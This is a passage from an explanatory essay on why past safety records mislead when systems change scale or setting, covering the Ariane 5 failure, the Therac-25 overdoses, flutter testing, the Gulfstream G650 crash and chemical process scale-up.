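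One safe landing is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster, and the critics could have been right about the risk even though the crew came home. The char count is better evidence, because NASA had predicted that a steeper return would reduce the damage, and the count fell by about nine-tenths. Some damage remained, so gas was probably still cracking the Avcoat. From Artemis III onwards, NASA plans to use a more porous Avcoat and return to longer flights through the atmosphere, which will expose the new material to the kind of re-entry that damaged the first shield.

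## Software carried over from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5

A program that has worked for years can fail on its first day in a new machine because its inputs there are different. Europe lost the first Ariane 5 rocket this way on 4 June 1996, when its guidance units ran software from the reliable Ariane 4. Software looks like the easiest part of a design to reuse because it does not crack or corrode, and it has no weight, so the square-cube law does not apply to it. Every copy is also exact, without the scatter that made some Comet cabins last several times as long as others.

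### Why a program's record depends on its inputs

Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, treat a program as a fixed rule that turns a sequence of inputs into an output:

Aₙ = F(Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, E₁)

where E₁ to Eₙ are the inputs so far and Aₙ is the latest output. Unless the program uses random numbers or something similar, the same sequence of inputs always gives the same output. If some sequences give a wrong output, they have done so since the day the programmers finished, but nobody notices until one of them arrives.

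A program's failure rate depends on how often its environment gives it a sequence of inputs that makes it fail. If the environment changes, a program that has never failed can become certain to fail, with no change to its code. Schäbe and Braband conclude that engineers can apply a component's record to a new use only if the component is unchanged, the environment is similar, and every failure was recorded.

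How long a program has been running can also affect its results. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) describes how an American Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile in 1991, and 28 soldiers died. The battery's software counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a stored value for one tenth, which a binary computer cannot hold exactly. The error grew for as long as the system ran, though nothing had worn out, and a restart would have cleared it.

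### The first flight of Ariane 5

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and motion. One was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software. Their design was nearly the same as on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a single conversion between two number formats.

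Before launch, each unit had to align itself by finding which way was down and which way was north. During alignment, the software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can be very large, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only be a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767.

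About 30 seconds after lift-off the horizontal bias went above 32,767. The conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut down its processor, as the specification required after any error of this kind. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later and then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer used as if it were flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, began to break up, and destroyed itself at an altitude of about 4 kilometres. *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) cites press reports of an uninsured loss of half a billion dollars.

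The alignment calculation served no purpose once the rocket had left the pad. Engineers had kept it running on earlier Ariane models in case someone stopped the countdown in its last seconds. Leaving it on for 50 seconds let the crew restart the countdown without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The Inquiry Board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well. On Ariane 5 the function would have switched itself off about ten seconds after it failed.

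### Why nobody caught the error

The programmers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail and added protection to four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because the unit's computer had a workload target of 80 percent, and because they believed that these three either were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

Jézéquel and Meyer point out that the assumption of a large margin was correct for Ariane 4. Horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5, so if the bias grew in proportion to velocity, an Ariane 4 at the same point in its flight would have reached only about a fifth of the limit. But the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the assumption against trajectory data, and the code contained no justification for relying on it. So a reviewer of Ariane 5 had little chance of noticing that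 it depended on Ariane 4's flight path.

The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the units. The supplier therefore never tested them with that trajectory, although it did test them in harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 would meet. Engineers could have simulated the trajectory by feeding in artificial acceleration signals while a turntable rotated the unit, and the Inquiry Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

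Simulations of the complete flight could also have revealed the fault. The project first planned to include the real inertial reference units, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, arguing that the artificial signals were not precise enough to check the accuracy of the navigation, that only a model could imitate equipment failures, and that the simulator worked in steps of 6 milliseconds while the units worked in steps of 1. It also considered the units fully qualified already. The Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments but thought it better to give up some precision than to leave critical equipment out of the only test of the whole system. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the recorded trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

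Ariane 4 had flown 116 times by 2003, with three failures, none caused by its guidance software. By the 3/n rule, that record puts the rate of guidance software failures below about 1 in 39 flights. More flights would have lowered this bound without testing the conversion on values as large as Ariane 5's.

The backup unit gave no protection because it ran the same software on the same measurements as the main unit, so a software fault that shut down one would also shut down the other. A backup is far more useful against random failures. If two units break down independently, each on one flight in a thousand, both break down on about one flight in a million. The Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had planned only for random hardware failures, for which shutting down a faulty unit and switching to the other is sensible. The programme's engineers had assumed software was correct until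 shown to be at fault, and the Inquiry Board recommended assuming it was faulty until shown to be correct.

Experts disagreed about what kind of mistake this was. The Inquiry Board blamed specification and design errors in the software. Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, argued that the only cause was a fault in the engineering of the whole system. Jézéquel and Meyer called it a "reuse specification error" because the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure document and not in the code. They wanted every reusable piece of code to state the limits on its inputs, which Meyer's own programming language, Eiffel, supports. Stated limits would have helped reviewers only if someone had compared them with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the requirements omitted. Le Lann's explanation is therefore more fundamental, although the Inquiry Board's recommendations covered both problems.

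### The Therac-25

The Ariane 4 software had been safe in its original setting, but the software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had a fault that was also present on an earlier machine, where other equipment kept it from harming patients. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Three of them died from the effects, including one who was already terminally ill. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government records.

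The machine treated shallow tumours with a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target that turned it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. The main hazard was the strong beam reaching a patient with the turntable in the wrong position.

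The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped to build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks, devices that physically stop the beam if the machine is not set up correctly. AECL based the Therac-25's software on that of the Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20, but it left out some of the hardware interlocks and relied more on software for that protection.

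In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. The machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error could make the software miss a correction made during that time. The machine had set the beam to X-ray strength but moved the turntable to the electron position. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000. The radiation overwhelmed the detectors, so the console showed too small a dose, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. After the same error occurred in April, another Tyler patient died.

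The clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. During that time the operator had learned to type faster, and the error appeared only when someone edited quickly. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practise before he could reproduce it. The clinic's growing experience had thus made the failure more likely.

### What the interlocks had hidden

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, checked whether the Therac-20 had the same fault. Whenever a new class of students began to use his Therac-20, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that particular sequences of corrections blew the fuses because of the same error that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20, independent circuits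 prevented the beam from turning on.

The blown fuses were precursors to an overdose, which only a hardware interlock had prevented. Fuses had blown ever since the centre acquired the machine, but this had seemed only a nuisance.

A short calculation shows why the Therac-20's injury-free record was so misleading. If the software sets up the beam wrongly with probability p, and the interlocks fail to stop the beam with probability q, then

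chance of an overdose = p × q

Suppose the software makes an error in one of every 10,000 treatments (p) and the interlocks miss one error in 1,000 (q). That gives one overdose in 10 million treatments, so a hospital could use the machine for decades without seeing one. Without the interlocks, the same software would cause one overdose in 10,000 treatments. The injury record measures only the product of p and q. Measuring p alone requires counting how often the interlocks act, as Borger's fuses did.

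AECL's March 1983 safety analysis did not make this distinction. It left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing, including use "under field conditions", had reduced them, and it noted that software does not wear out. The first commercial Therac-25 had appeared only in late 1982, so much of that field use was probably on the earlier machines. The analysis gave a probability of 4 in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode, but did not justify the figure.

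The Therac-25's record was also weaker than it seemed. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had given roughly 50,000 treatments before the first known overdose. By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with an overdose rate as high as about one in 17,000 treatments. Six overdoses in their estimated total of 100,000 treatments give the same rate. Leveson, in *Medical Devices* (1995), argues that AECL confused reliability with safety, since software can work correctly tens of thousands of times and still be deadly when it fails.

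The hospitals did not have an accurate count of the injuries either. In February 1986 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its machine could not have caused a patient's burns and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then the company knew of an apparent overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and of a lawsuit over another in Georgia. After the Hamilton accident it had blamed a faulty switch, though it could not prove this, and claimed that a modification had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima staff later wrote that this claim was one reason they had not suspected the machine.

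A year later, a different software error caused a second overdose at Yakima. The software added one to a counter each time it ran its checks, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button during one of those passes, while the turntable was in the wrong position. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. As on Ariane 5, a number became too large for its storage, but this error did not depend on a change of surroundings. It could have occurred on any Therac-25, on any working day, if the operator pressed the button at the wrong moment.

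AECL corrected both errors and, under pressure from regulators and users, added hardware that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and independently monitored the turntable. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every dangerous software error, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. AECL's final safety analysis still assigned every kind of software error the same failure rate and justified that rate by the software's past performance. New code has no record, so rewriting the program would not necessarily have been safer, but Leveson and Turner thought a clean, simple rewrite often is. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson observed that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them.

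## How flight testing extends an aircraft's safe limits

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft is safe to fly. A new design has no safety record, so its first envelope is small. Test crews enlarge it in small steps, with measurements and a stopping rule at each step, a process called envelope expansion. A test aircraft therefore approaches its limits over many flights, whereas Ariane 5 went straight to its new trajectory in a single launch.

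Testing for flutter, the self-feeding oscillation that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, shows the procedure most clearly. Engineers first calculate the speed at which flutter should begin, then check the calculation against wind-tunnel models and a vibration test of the aircraft on the ground. The pilot flies slightly faster than the last cleared speed and holds the new speed. The crew shakes the structure, sensors record how quickly the vibration dies away, and engineers on the ground compare the result with their prediction. If the vibration dies away fast enough and the comparison shows nothing unexpected, the test director clears the next speed; otherwise, testing stops.

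### Shaking the aircraft

In the early years of aviation, pilots flew a new aircraft to its top speed to see whether it held together. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995), published by NASA, traces the first formal flutter test to the German engineer von Schlippe in 1935. He shook aircraft with a rotating off-centre weight at progressively higher airspeeds and plotted the size of the vibration, which should grow without limit as the aircraft nears its flutter speed. German testers used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed. Weak shaking equipment and poor instruments were the probable causes.

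Shaking matters because an aircraft can fly beyond its flutter speed without trouble if nothing disturbs it enough. In a 1950s test, a pilot jerked the rudder to shake an aircraft's tail fin, and the fin did not flutter. When the crew later used small rockets to shake it harder, it fluttered 5 knots below the speed it had already survived. In 1986 a small aircraft, the Transavia PL12, passed a flutter test in which the only disturbances were control jerks and ordinary turbulence. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently.

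Later test aircraft carried stronger and more controllable shakers, such as oscillating vanes on the wingtips. The F-14 fighter needed 489 rounds of shaking to clear its basic envelope, and the Gulfstream III business jet needed 177.

### Extending the damping curve to zero

After a shake, engineers work out the damping from how fast the swings shrink:

ζ = ln(x₀ / xₙ) / 2πn

where x₀ is the size of one swing and xₙ is its size n cycles later. The result, ζ, is the same measure of damping as c in the formula for the Millennium Bridge. If the swings halve in four cycles, the damping is about 2.8 percent. Engineers plot this figure against speed and extend the curve to zero, where flutter begins.

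The method works when damping falls gradually. In tests of a KC-135 tanker with new wingtips, damping shrank as two vibrations, at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles per second, began to act together. The testers saw this and stopped in time. On an F-16 fighter carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight line through the measurements closely predicted where the damping would reach zero. Oscillations in that configuration grow only to a limited size, so the pilot could safely fly on and check the prediction.

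Damping can also stay almost level and then drop suddenly. Suppose a wing has two vibrations, at 4 and 6 cycles per second, and the air links them more strongly as the speed rises. If flutter begins at 500 knots, the standard equations give the following figures. The last column shows the flutter margin.

| Speed | Damping of the critical vibration | Flutter speed predicted from the last two damping figures | Flutter margin, as a share of its value at zero speed |
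|---|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 3.0% | | 87% |
| 350 knots | 3.0% | None, as there is no trend | 76% |
| 400 knots | 2.9% | 1,850 knots | 59% |
| 450 knots | 2.8% | 1,850 knots | 34% |
| 475 knots | 2.5% | About 680 knots | 19% |
| 500 knots | 0 | Flutter | 0 |

At 475 knots the damping has only just begun to drop, and extrapolating the trend still places the onset of flutter about 200 knots higher. The next 25-knot increase, the same size as the last, destroys the wing.

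For this reason, Kehoe calls extrapolating from one test point to the next "questionable" and doubts that it can give enough warning of a sudden drop. The most dangerous moment is the acceleration between two test points, when engineers have only the raw sensor traces to rely on. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques*, a paper from a 1958 symposium, describes one aircraft on which extrapolation predicted flutter and another on which no valid extrapolation was possible.

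### The flutter margin

In 1964 N. H. Zimmerman and J. T. Weissenburger of McDonnell Aircraft proposed tracking a different quantity. Flutter of this kind develops as the air draws the frequencies of two vibrations together, and the frequencies start to move long before the damping does. In the example, the gap between them has already narrowed from 2 cycles per second to 1.5 by 400 knots. Zimmerman and Weissenburger combined the frequencies and the damping in one number, derived from a standard mathematical test of whether a system is stable. For a lightly damped structure it is approximately

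F = (ω₂² − ω₁²)² × β₁β₂ / (β₁ + β₂)²

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the frequencies of the two vibrations and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which they die away. F shrinks as the frequencies approach each other, and it reaches zero when either vibration stops dying away, which is the start of flutter.

In theory, F is a quadratic function of dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, which grows with the square of speed. Three measurements are enough to determine the curve. In the example, a curve through the values at 300, 350 and 400 knots reaches zero at about 500 knots, so the testers could estimate the flutter speed while the damping still looked adequate.

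The example makes the method look better than it is, because its equations meet the theory's assumptions exactly. In *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, Lind (2003) tried five methods on a real wing that NASA flew until it broke. The wing was 18 inches long, weighed less than 3 pounds and flew attached to an F-15 fighter. It fluttered at about 460 knots, after four flights and 21 test points. The damping showed no trend towards flutter until about 350 knots. With data only from below that speed, both damping extrapolation and the flutter margin gave scattered predictions, and sometimes no usable prediction. Once the data included points above 350 knots, both methods' predictions approached the actual flutter speed.

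In theory, the flutter margin predicts flutter earlier than the older method, but it did no better at low speed, partly because it needs the same measurements and some were too poor to use. The shakers did not excite the critical vibration consistently, and only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable damping figure.

Lind also tested the flutterometer, which starts from a theoretical model of the wing. It widens the model's uncertainty range until it covers the sensor data, then finds the lowest speed at which any version of the model within that range would flutter. It gave a cautious and reasonable estimate from the first few test points, but the estimate never rose to the true speed. Lind suggests relying on the flutterometer for the early steps and on the measured trends for the later ones. Since the 1970s, computers have estimated damping almost as soon as the data arrive, so the test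 director can see the trend before clearing the next speed.

Regulators require a fixed margin to cover whatever the tests miss. Under the FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), manufacturers must show that an airliner is free of flutter at speeds up to 15 percent above its design dive speed, the highest speed it is designed to reach. The dive speed is itself at least 25 percent above the design cruising speed under one option in *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* of the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations.

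Pilots test only up to a demonstrated dive speed, and manufacturers normally use analysis to cover higher speeds. The wing in the example could have a design dive speed of at most 435 knots, where its damping would still be 2.9 percent. Measurements up to that speed would give almost no sign of the sudden loss of damping at 500 knots, so the case for the 15 percent margin above the design dive speed would depend on the calculation. The tests support the calculation by checking it at speeds the pilot can safely reach.

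### Four conditions for testing in steps

Stepwise testing depends on four conditions. Testers must be able to measure something that changes before the failure does its damage. Each step must be smaller than the margin that remains. Testers must have a theory to compare the measurements with, since the measured damping in the example looks reassuring on its own. Someone must be watching for results that do not fit and have the authority to stop when one appears.

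The conditions apply beyond flutter. In 2011 a test team at Gulfstream, an American business jet maker, lost an aircraft and its crew despite having good instruments, a prediction and a stopping rule.

### The Gulfstream G650

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 crashed at Roswell, New Mexico, during a take-off test with one engine throttled back to simulate a failure. The two pilots and two engineers on board survived the impact but died in the fire. The NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012) found that the right wing had stalled as the aircraft left the ground.

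A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and the airflow separates from its upper surface, which reduces lift. An aircraft stalls at a smaller angle close to the ground than in free air. Gulfstream estimated the G650's stall angle at 14.7 degrees in free air and subtracted 1.6 degrees for the effect of the ground, which gave 13.1. It set the cockpit's stall warning at 12.3 degrees. On the accident flight the wing stalled at 11.2 degrees, so the warning came too late.

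Two earlier flights had given a clue. On 16 November 2010 the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right just after lift-off, without any command from the pilot. The team on site decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far, and they repeated the test at once. Under the US Naval Test Pilot School's manual, "evaluation stops until the results are analyzed and explained" after an unexpected result.

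On 14 March 2011 the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right again. This time the pilots, while still in the cockpit, attributed the roll to a stall, and the engineer who led the take-off tests also worried that the wing had stalled. But the data showed an angle of attack of only 11.5 degrees, and the company had predicted that the wing would not stall below 13. The engineer and a senior test pilot trusted the prediction over the evidence of a stall. They concluded that the aircraft had slipped sideways, and that the slip was worse because the yaw damper, a system that steadies the aircraft, was switched off. Later analysis showed that the wing had stalled on both flights, at 11.6 and 11 degrees.

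Gulfstream had handled a similar roll better during tests of its earlier GIV jet. After that roll scraped a wingtip along the runway, the company analysed it and found that the wing had stalled 2 degrees below its free-air stall angle. The two G650 rolls did no damage, which probably made them easier to dismiss, as with the early O-ring and foam damage on the shuttle.

The team also weakened its warnings. In March 2011, the lead take-off engineer misinterpreted flight data and reduced the allowance for the ground from 2 degrees to 1.6. That month the company raised the stall warning threshold from 85 to 90 percent of the usable range of angles, because the warning kept going off and spoiling tests. The March roll began at about 86 percent, so the warning would probably have gone off at the old setting.

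Meanwhile the team was concentrating on speed, because Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off from a 6,000-foot runway. To do that, the aircraft had to be flying no faster than a target speed when it reached a height of 35 feet. It kept exceeding the target, by 4 to 12 knots on the day of the accident. The target was wrong, because engineers had set it with a method carried over from an earlier jet and had not checked it against the G650's test data. The team instead assumed the pilot's technique was at fault and had the pilot raise the nose sooner and pause for less time at the planned 9 degrees.

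Each change brought the wing closer to a stall, but the team could not see this from the speed it was trying to correct. On the tenth take-off that day, the wing's angle to the air peaked at 10.3 degrees, less than a degree below the angle at which it stalled two runs later. On the twelfth, the pilot did not pause at all, and the nose was about a degree higher at lift-off than on the tenth, an increase larger than the remaining margin.

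The day before, the lead take-off engineer had told the team to abandon a run if the nose reached 11 degrees early in the take-off. But nobody wrote this limit on the test cards, and pilots and engineers differed on how long the related 9-degree target applied. On the tenth take-off, the nose reached 11 degrees half a second after lift-off. An engineer on the ground remarked that it was a little high, the pilot explained why, and testing continued. Gulfstream had not assigned anyone on the ground to monitor the angle and stop the test.

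Gulfstream had publicly promised certification by the third quarter of 2011. Two days before the crash, the FAA wrote to the company that the pace of its schedule "has proven to be unrealistic". Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed, while conceding that an ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. The NTSB concluded that the pressure did contribute, because the company lacked procedures strong enough to counter it. The order of the work supports that conclusion, since the team went ahead with the take-off tests before anyone had finished analysing the earlier runs, which could have shown that the target speeds were too low.

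After the accident, Gulfstream calculated that flying close to the ground reduced the stall angle by up to 3.25 degrees, about twice its earlier allowance. It raised the target speed for the accident conditions from 135 to 150 knots, made the stall warning adjust for height above the ground, and kept the 6,000-foot guarantee by adding 5 percent more thrust. It also began running simulations at the test site and decided to stop testing whenever the aircraft performed worse than the simulations predicted, until engineers could explain the difference. The FAA certified the G650 in September 2012.

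## How chemical processes are taken from laboratory to plant

Chemical engineers also approach full scale in steps, but their steps are much larger than in a flight test. Every new vessel takes time and money to build, so a process may pass through only two or three sizes, each tens or thousands of times larger than the last. Successful batches at every size may not reveal a second reaction that starts only when cooling fails, as happened at T2. Engineers therefore also run small experiments that imitate conditions in a large vessel after something has gone wrong.

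### From the flask to the plant

Chemists first run a reaction at the bench, where they learn whether it works and which conditions give the best yield, but little about how much heat it produces.

The next stage uses calorimeters, which measure heat. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) leaflet *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* lists the main types of test. In a screening test, a chemist warms a small sample, often less than a gram, and records the temperature at which it starts to give off heat. An isothermal calorimeter holds the intended reaction at its working temperature and measures how much heat the reaction releases and how fast. An adiabatic calorimeter lets almost no heat escape, so the sample behaves like the middle of a very large tank.

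Running a pilot plant for weeks with real materials reveals problems such as corrosion, or impurities that build up as the plant recycles unreacted chemicals. Merrow (2024), in *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects*, describes a plastics recycling project that skipped this stage because the chemistry had worked well at the bench. The bench tests had used simulated waste. Real waste contained cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum, and the process could not handle one of the contaminants. The company discovered this while building the commercial plant, and had to stop and build a pilot.

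Some companies build a process development unit, which covers only the new steps, instead of a full pilot plant. In data on chemical processes from IPA, an industrial-project consultancy headed by Edward Merrow, the median cost was $8 million for a development unit and $15 million for a full pilot plant, and each took more than two years from early planning to the end of start-up. Development units provided the essential design data only 40 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for pilot plants.

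In the full plant, operators usually start with air or water, then test the equipment at working temperature and pressure, and only then add the real chemicals. This start-up is the first time all the full-size equipment runs together.

### The temperature after a cooling failure

If no heat escapes, a reaction warms its mixture by

ΔT = Q / c

where Q is the heat released per kilogram of mixture and c is the specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by 1°C. Engineers call ΔT the adiabatic temperature rise. It does not depend on the size of the vessel, so a measurement on a small sample also applies to a tank of many tonnes.

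Operators often feed in one ingredient slowly, so that most of it reacts as it arrives. If the cooling fails and they stop the feed, only the unreacted material can still produce heat. The highest temperature the intended reaction can then reach is

T_max = T + XΔT

where T is the working temperature and X is the share of the reaction still to come. If operators put everything in at the start, X can be as high as 1.

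Francis Stoessel, a Swiss process safety specialist, gave an example in a 2020 lecture of a vessel holding 2.5 tonnes of mixture in acetone solvent at 40°C. The reaction releases 230 kilojoules per kilogram, and the mixture's specific heat is 1.7 kilojoules per kilogram per °C, so the full reaction would raise the temperature by 135°C if no heat escaped. At most 30 percent of the reaction is still to come at any moment, so the highest temperature is 40 + 0.3 × 135, or about 81°C.

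Whether 81°C is dangerous depends on whether the mixture decomposes at that temperature. If no heat escapes, the time a decomposition takes to reach its fastest rate is approximately

t = cRT² / qE

where T is now the starting temperature in kelvin, q is the heat released per kilogram per second at that temperature, R is the gas constant, and E, the activation energy, measures how steeply the reaction speeds up as it warms. Stoessel gives the case of a decomposition that could heat its mixture by 250°C and releases 10 watts per kilogram at 150°C. With an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole, a common value, the formula gives about 50 minutes. If the same mixture started at 102°C, it would take 24 hours. Stoessel uses this 24-hour temperature as the limit of thermal stability, because operators would probably have time to restore the cooling. For the acetone mixture it is 130°C.

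Stoessel ranks processes by comparing T_max with the 24-hour temperature and with a technical limit, which is the boiling point in an open vessel and the temperature at which the pressure reaches its permitted maximum in a closed one.

| Class | Order of the temperatures, lowest first | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T_max, technical limit, 24-hour temperature | No special measures |
| 2 | T_max, 24-hour temperature, technical limit | No special measures |
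| 3 | Technical limit, T_max, 24-hour temperature | Technical measures, such as a condenser |
| 4 | Technical limit, 24-hour temperature, T_max | Technical measures, which must work |
| 5 | 24-hour temperature, then the other two in either order | Redesign the process or provide emergency measures |

The acetone process is in class 3. Acetone boils at 56°C, and boiling takes up heat, so the mixture stays at that temperature while a condenser turns the vapour back into liquid. At 56°C the reaction gives off about 200 kilowatts, and the condenser can remove 250. Without the condenser, about 200 kilograms of acetone would boil off, enough to form a flammable cloud of about 5,900 cubic metres. Stoessel adds that emergency cooling must not depend on the plant's ordinary utilities, because one fault could then stop both the normal and the emergency cooling.

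The class depends on the procedure as well as the chemicals. If operators put everything in at the start, as at Morton's Paterson plant, T_max for the acetone mixture rises to 175°C, above the 24-hour temperature, and the process moves to class 4. With more than three times as much unreacted material, the reaction would give off at least 650 kilowatts at the boiling point, more than the condenser could remove. This assumes that the reaction rate grows at least in proportion to the unreacted material.

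In another of Stoessel's examples, a process runs safely at 30°C while operators add an ingredient slowly. If all of it went in at once, the reaction would heat the mixture to 200°C, far above its 24-hour temperature of 90°C, and decomposition could then heat it to 626°C. This puts the process in class 5. Stoessel's figures came from a calorimeter that holds a gram or less. They also showed that a relief valve set at 0.5 bar would open at 79°C, before the decomposition became a threat. A valve set at 4 bar would not open until 125°C, and the lower-set valve would need only about two-thirds of its diameter. At T2, investigators worked out the advantage of a lower setting only after the explosion.

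A cruder rule is to keep a batch at least 100°C below the temperature at which a test first shows a dangerous reaction. ACS GCIPR's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* uses this rule to put the safe limit for T2's process at about 100°C, far below its usual working temperature. The gap is this wide because a test can miss slow heating. A reaction whose rate halves with every 10°C of cooling runs about a thousand times more slowly 100°C below the temperature at which the instrument detected it, but even that rate may be enough to start a runaway in a large, well-insulated tank.

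### What a pilot plant cannot copy

A pilot plant can match the full plant in some respects only by differing in others. Suppose engineers enlarge a stirred vessel tenfold in every dimension, from 10 litres to 10,000. In a turbulent liquid, the power per litre that a stirrer of a given shape needs is proportional to the cube of its speed and the square of its diameter, and the mixing time is inversely proportional to its speed. The table compares the two vessels.

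| What the engineers keep the same | Time to mix | Power per litre | Cooled surface per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per litre | 4.6 times as long | Same | One-tenth |
| Mixing time | Same | 100 times as much | One-tenth |
| Speed of the stirrer's tips | 10 times as long | One-tenth | One-tenth |

Keeping the mixing time the same is rarely practical. If the small stirrer used 10 watts, the large one would need a megawatt, all of which would heat the liquid. In a continuous process, engineers also want the same residence time, the average time material spends in the vessel. They can get it by raising the flow in proportion to the volume, but each litre then releases as much heat as before and has only a tenth of the surface to remove it.

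Designers need to know which effect governs the result before they scale up a reaction. A slow reaction that gives off little heat mainly needs the right residence time. If a fast reaction competes with an unwanted one, mixing may matter most, because the unwanted reaction can take over wherever one ingredient is briefly too concentrated. Engineers can test this by slowing the stirrer in the small vessel to give the mixing time they expect in the plant. If the yield falls, mixing governs the result, and a pilot with a fast stirrer would have overstated the plant's yield.

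Solids are harder to scale up than liquids and gases. Merrow notes that a small crusher can produce quite different particle sizes from a large one, and that an accurate pilot for solids may have to be a tenth of commercial size or more. One project in IPA's database, which handled only liquids and gases and had only two new steps, went successfully from the bench to a commercial plant 350,000 times as large. The size of the jump is a poor measure of the danger unless engineers also know whether the operating regime changes.

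Extra equipment is a poor substitute for this knowledge. Merrow describes a biofuels project that skipped the pilot stage and added a second reactor and more catalyst to compensate for problems seen at the bench. Well into detailed engineering, the team found that it could not get its calculations of heat and material flows to balance, and paused the project indefinitely.

### Many small units in parallel

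Engineers can avoid some of these problems by copying a small unit many times instead of enlarging it. If a thousand tubes all have the tested diameter, length and flow, each has the same mixing, residence time and cooling surface per litre as the original. Experience with one tube is then good evidence about the others.

The parts that the tubes share are still new, especially the pipework that divides the flow among them. When flow is smooth and slow and the driving pressure is the same, the flow rate through a tube varies with the fourth power of its diameter. If deposits narrow one tube by a tenth, its flow falls by about a third and the fluid stays inside nearly a quarter longer. It may overheat or form more deposits, which would narrow the tube further. A single tube on a test bench, with its own pump, would not show this problem.

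Cost also limits the use of many small vessels in place of one large one. By a common rule of thumb, the cost of process equipment grows with capacity to the power of 0.6, so one vessel with a thousand times the capacity costs about 63 times as much, while a thousand copies cost up to a thousand times as much. Mass production can narrow the gap. The copies can also all fail together if they share a cooling supply or a design fault. Both guidance units on Ariane 5 failed because they shared a design fault.

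### The RAND study of pioneer plants

The best-known statistical study of plants that use unproven technology is the RAND Corporation's *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981). It analysed 44 plants in the United States and Canada, using confidential data from 34 companies. The sample was deliberately skewed towards innovative plants but included some standard ones for comparison.

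The study covered 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants. After adjustment for inflation, new regulations, strikes and changes in what the plant was to make, the earliest estimates averaged 49 percent of the final cost. Even estimates made when engineering was well advanced averaged 83 percent. Estimates were worse for plants with more unproven steps, but the share of the cost in unproven technology predicted the error better. For each additional 10 percent of the cost in such technology, the estimate was lower by about 3 percent of the final cost.

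The number of unproven steps had a stronger effect on production. The nine plants with none averaged 94 percent of their design capacity in the second half of their first year, compared with 66 percent for the rest. Of the 43 plants with production data, 22 missed the usual minimum goal of 85 percent. Merrow and colleagues fitted the formula

production = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

where production is a percentage of design capacity and N is the number of unproven steps. B is the percentage of the heat and material flow equations that engineers could base on data from earlier plants, W is a score from 0 to 5 for trouble with waste handling during development, and S is 1 for plants that process solids and 0 for others. For a liquids plant with half its equations known and a waste score of 2, the formula gives 94 percent with no new steps and 65 percent with three. If the plant with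 three new steps handled solids, it would give 47 percent.

The formula accounts for about 90 percent of the variation among these plants, but it would probably do worse on new plants because the authors picked the four variables that fitted best from a much longer list. They warned against relying on the exact figures.

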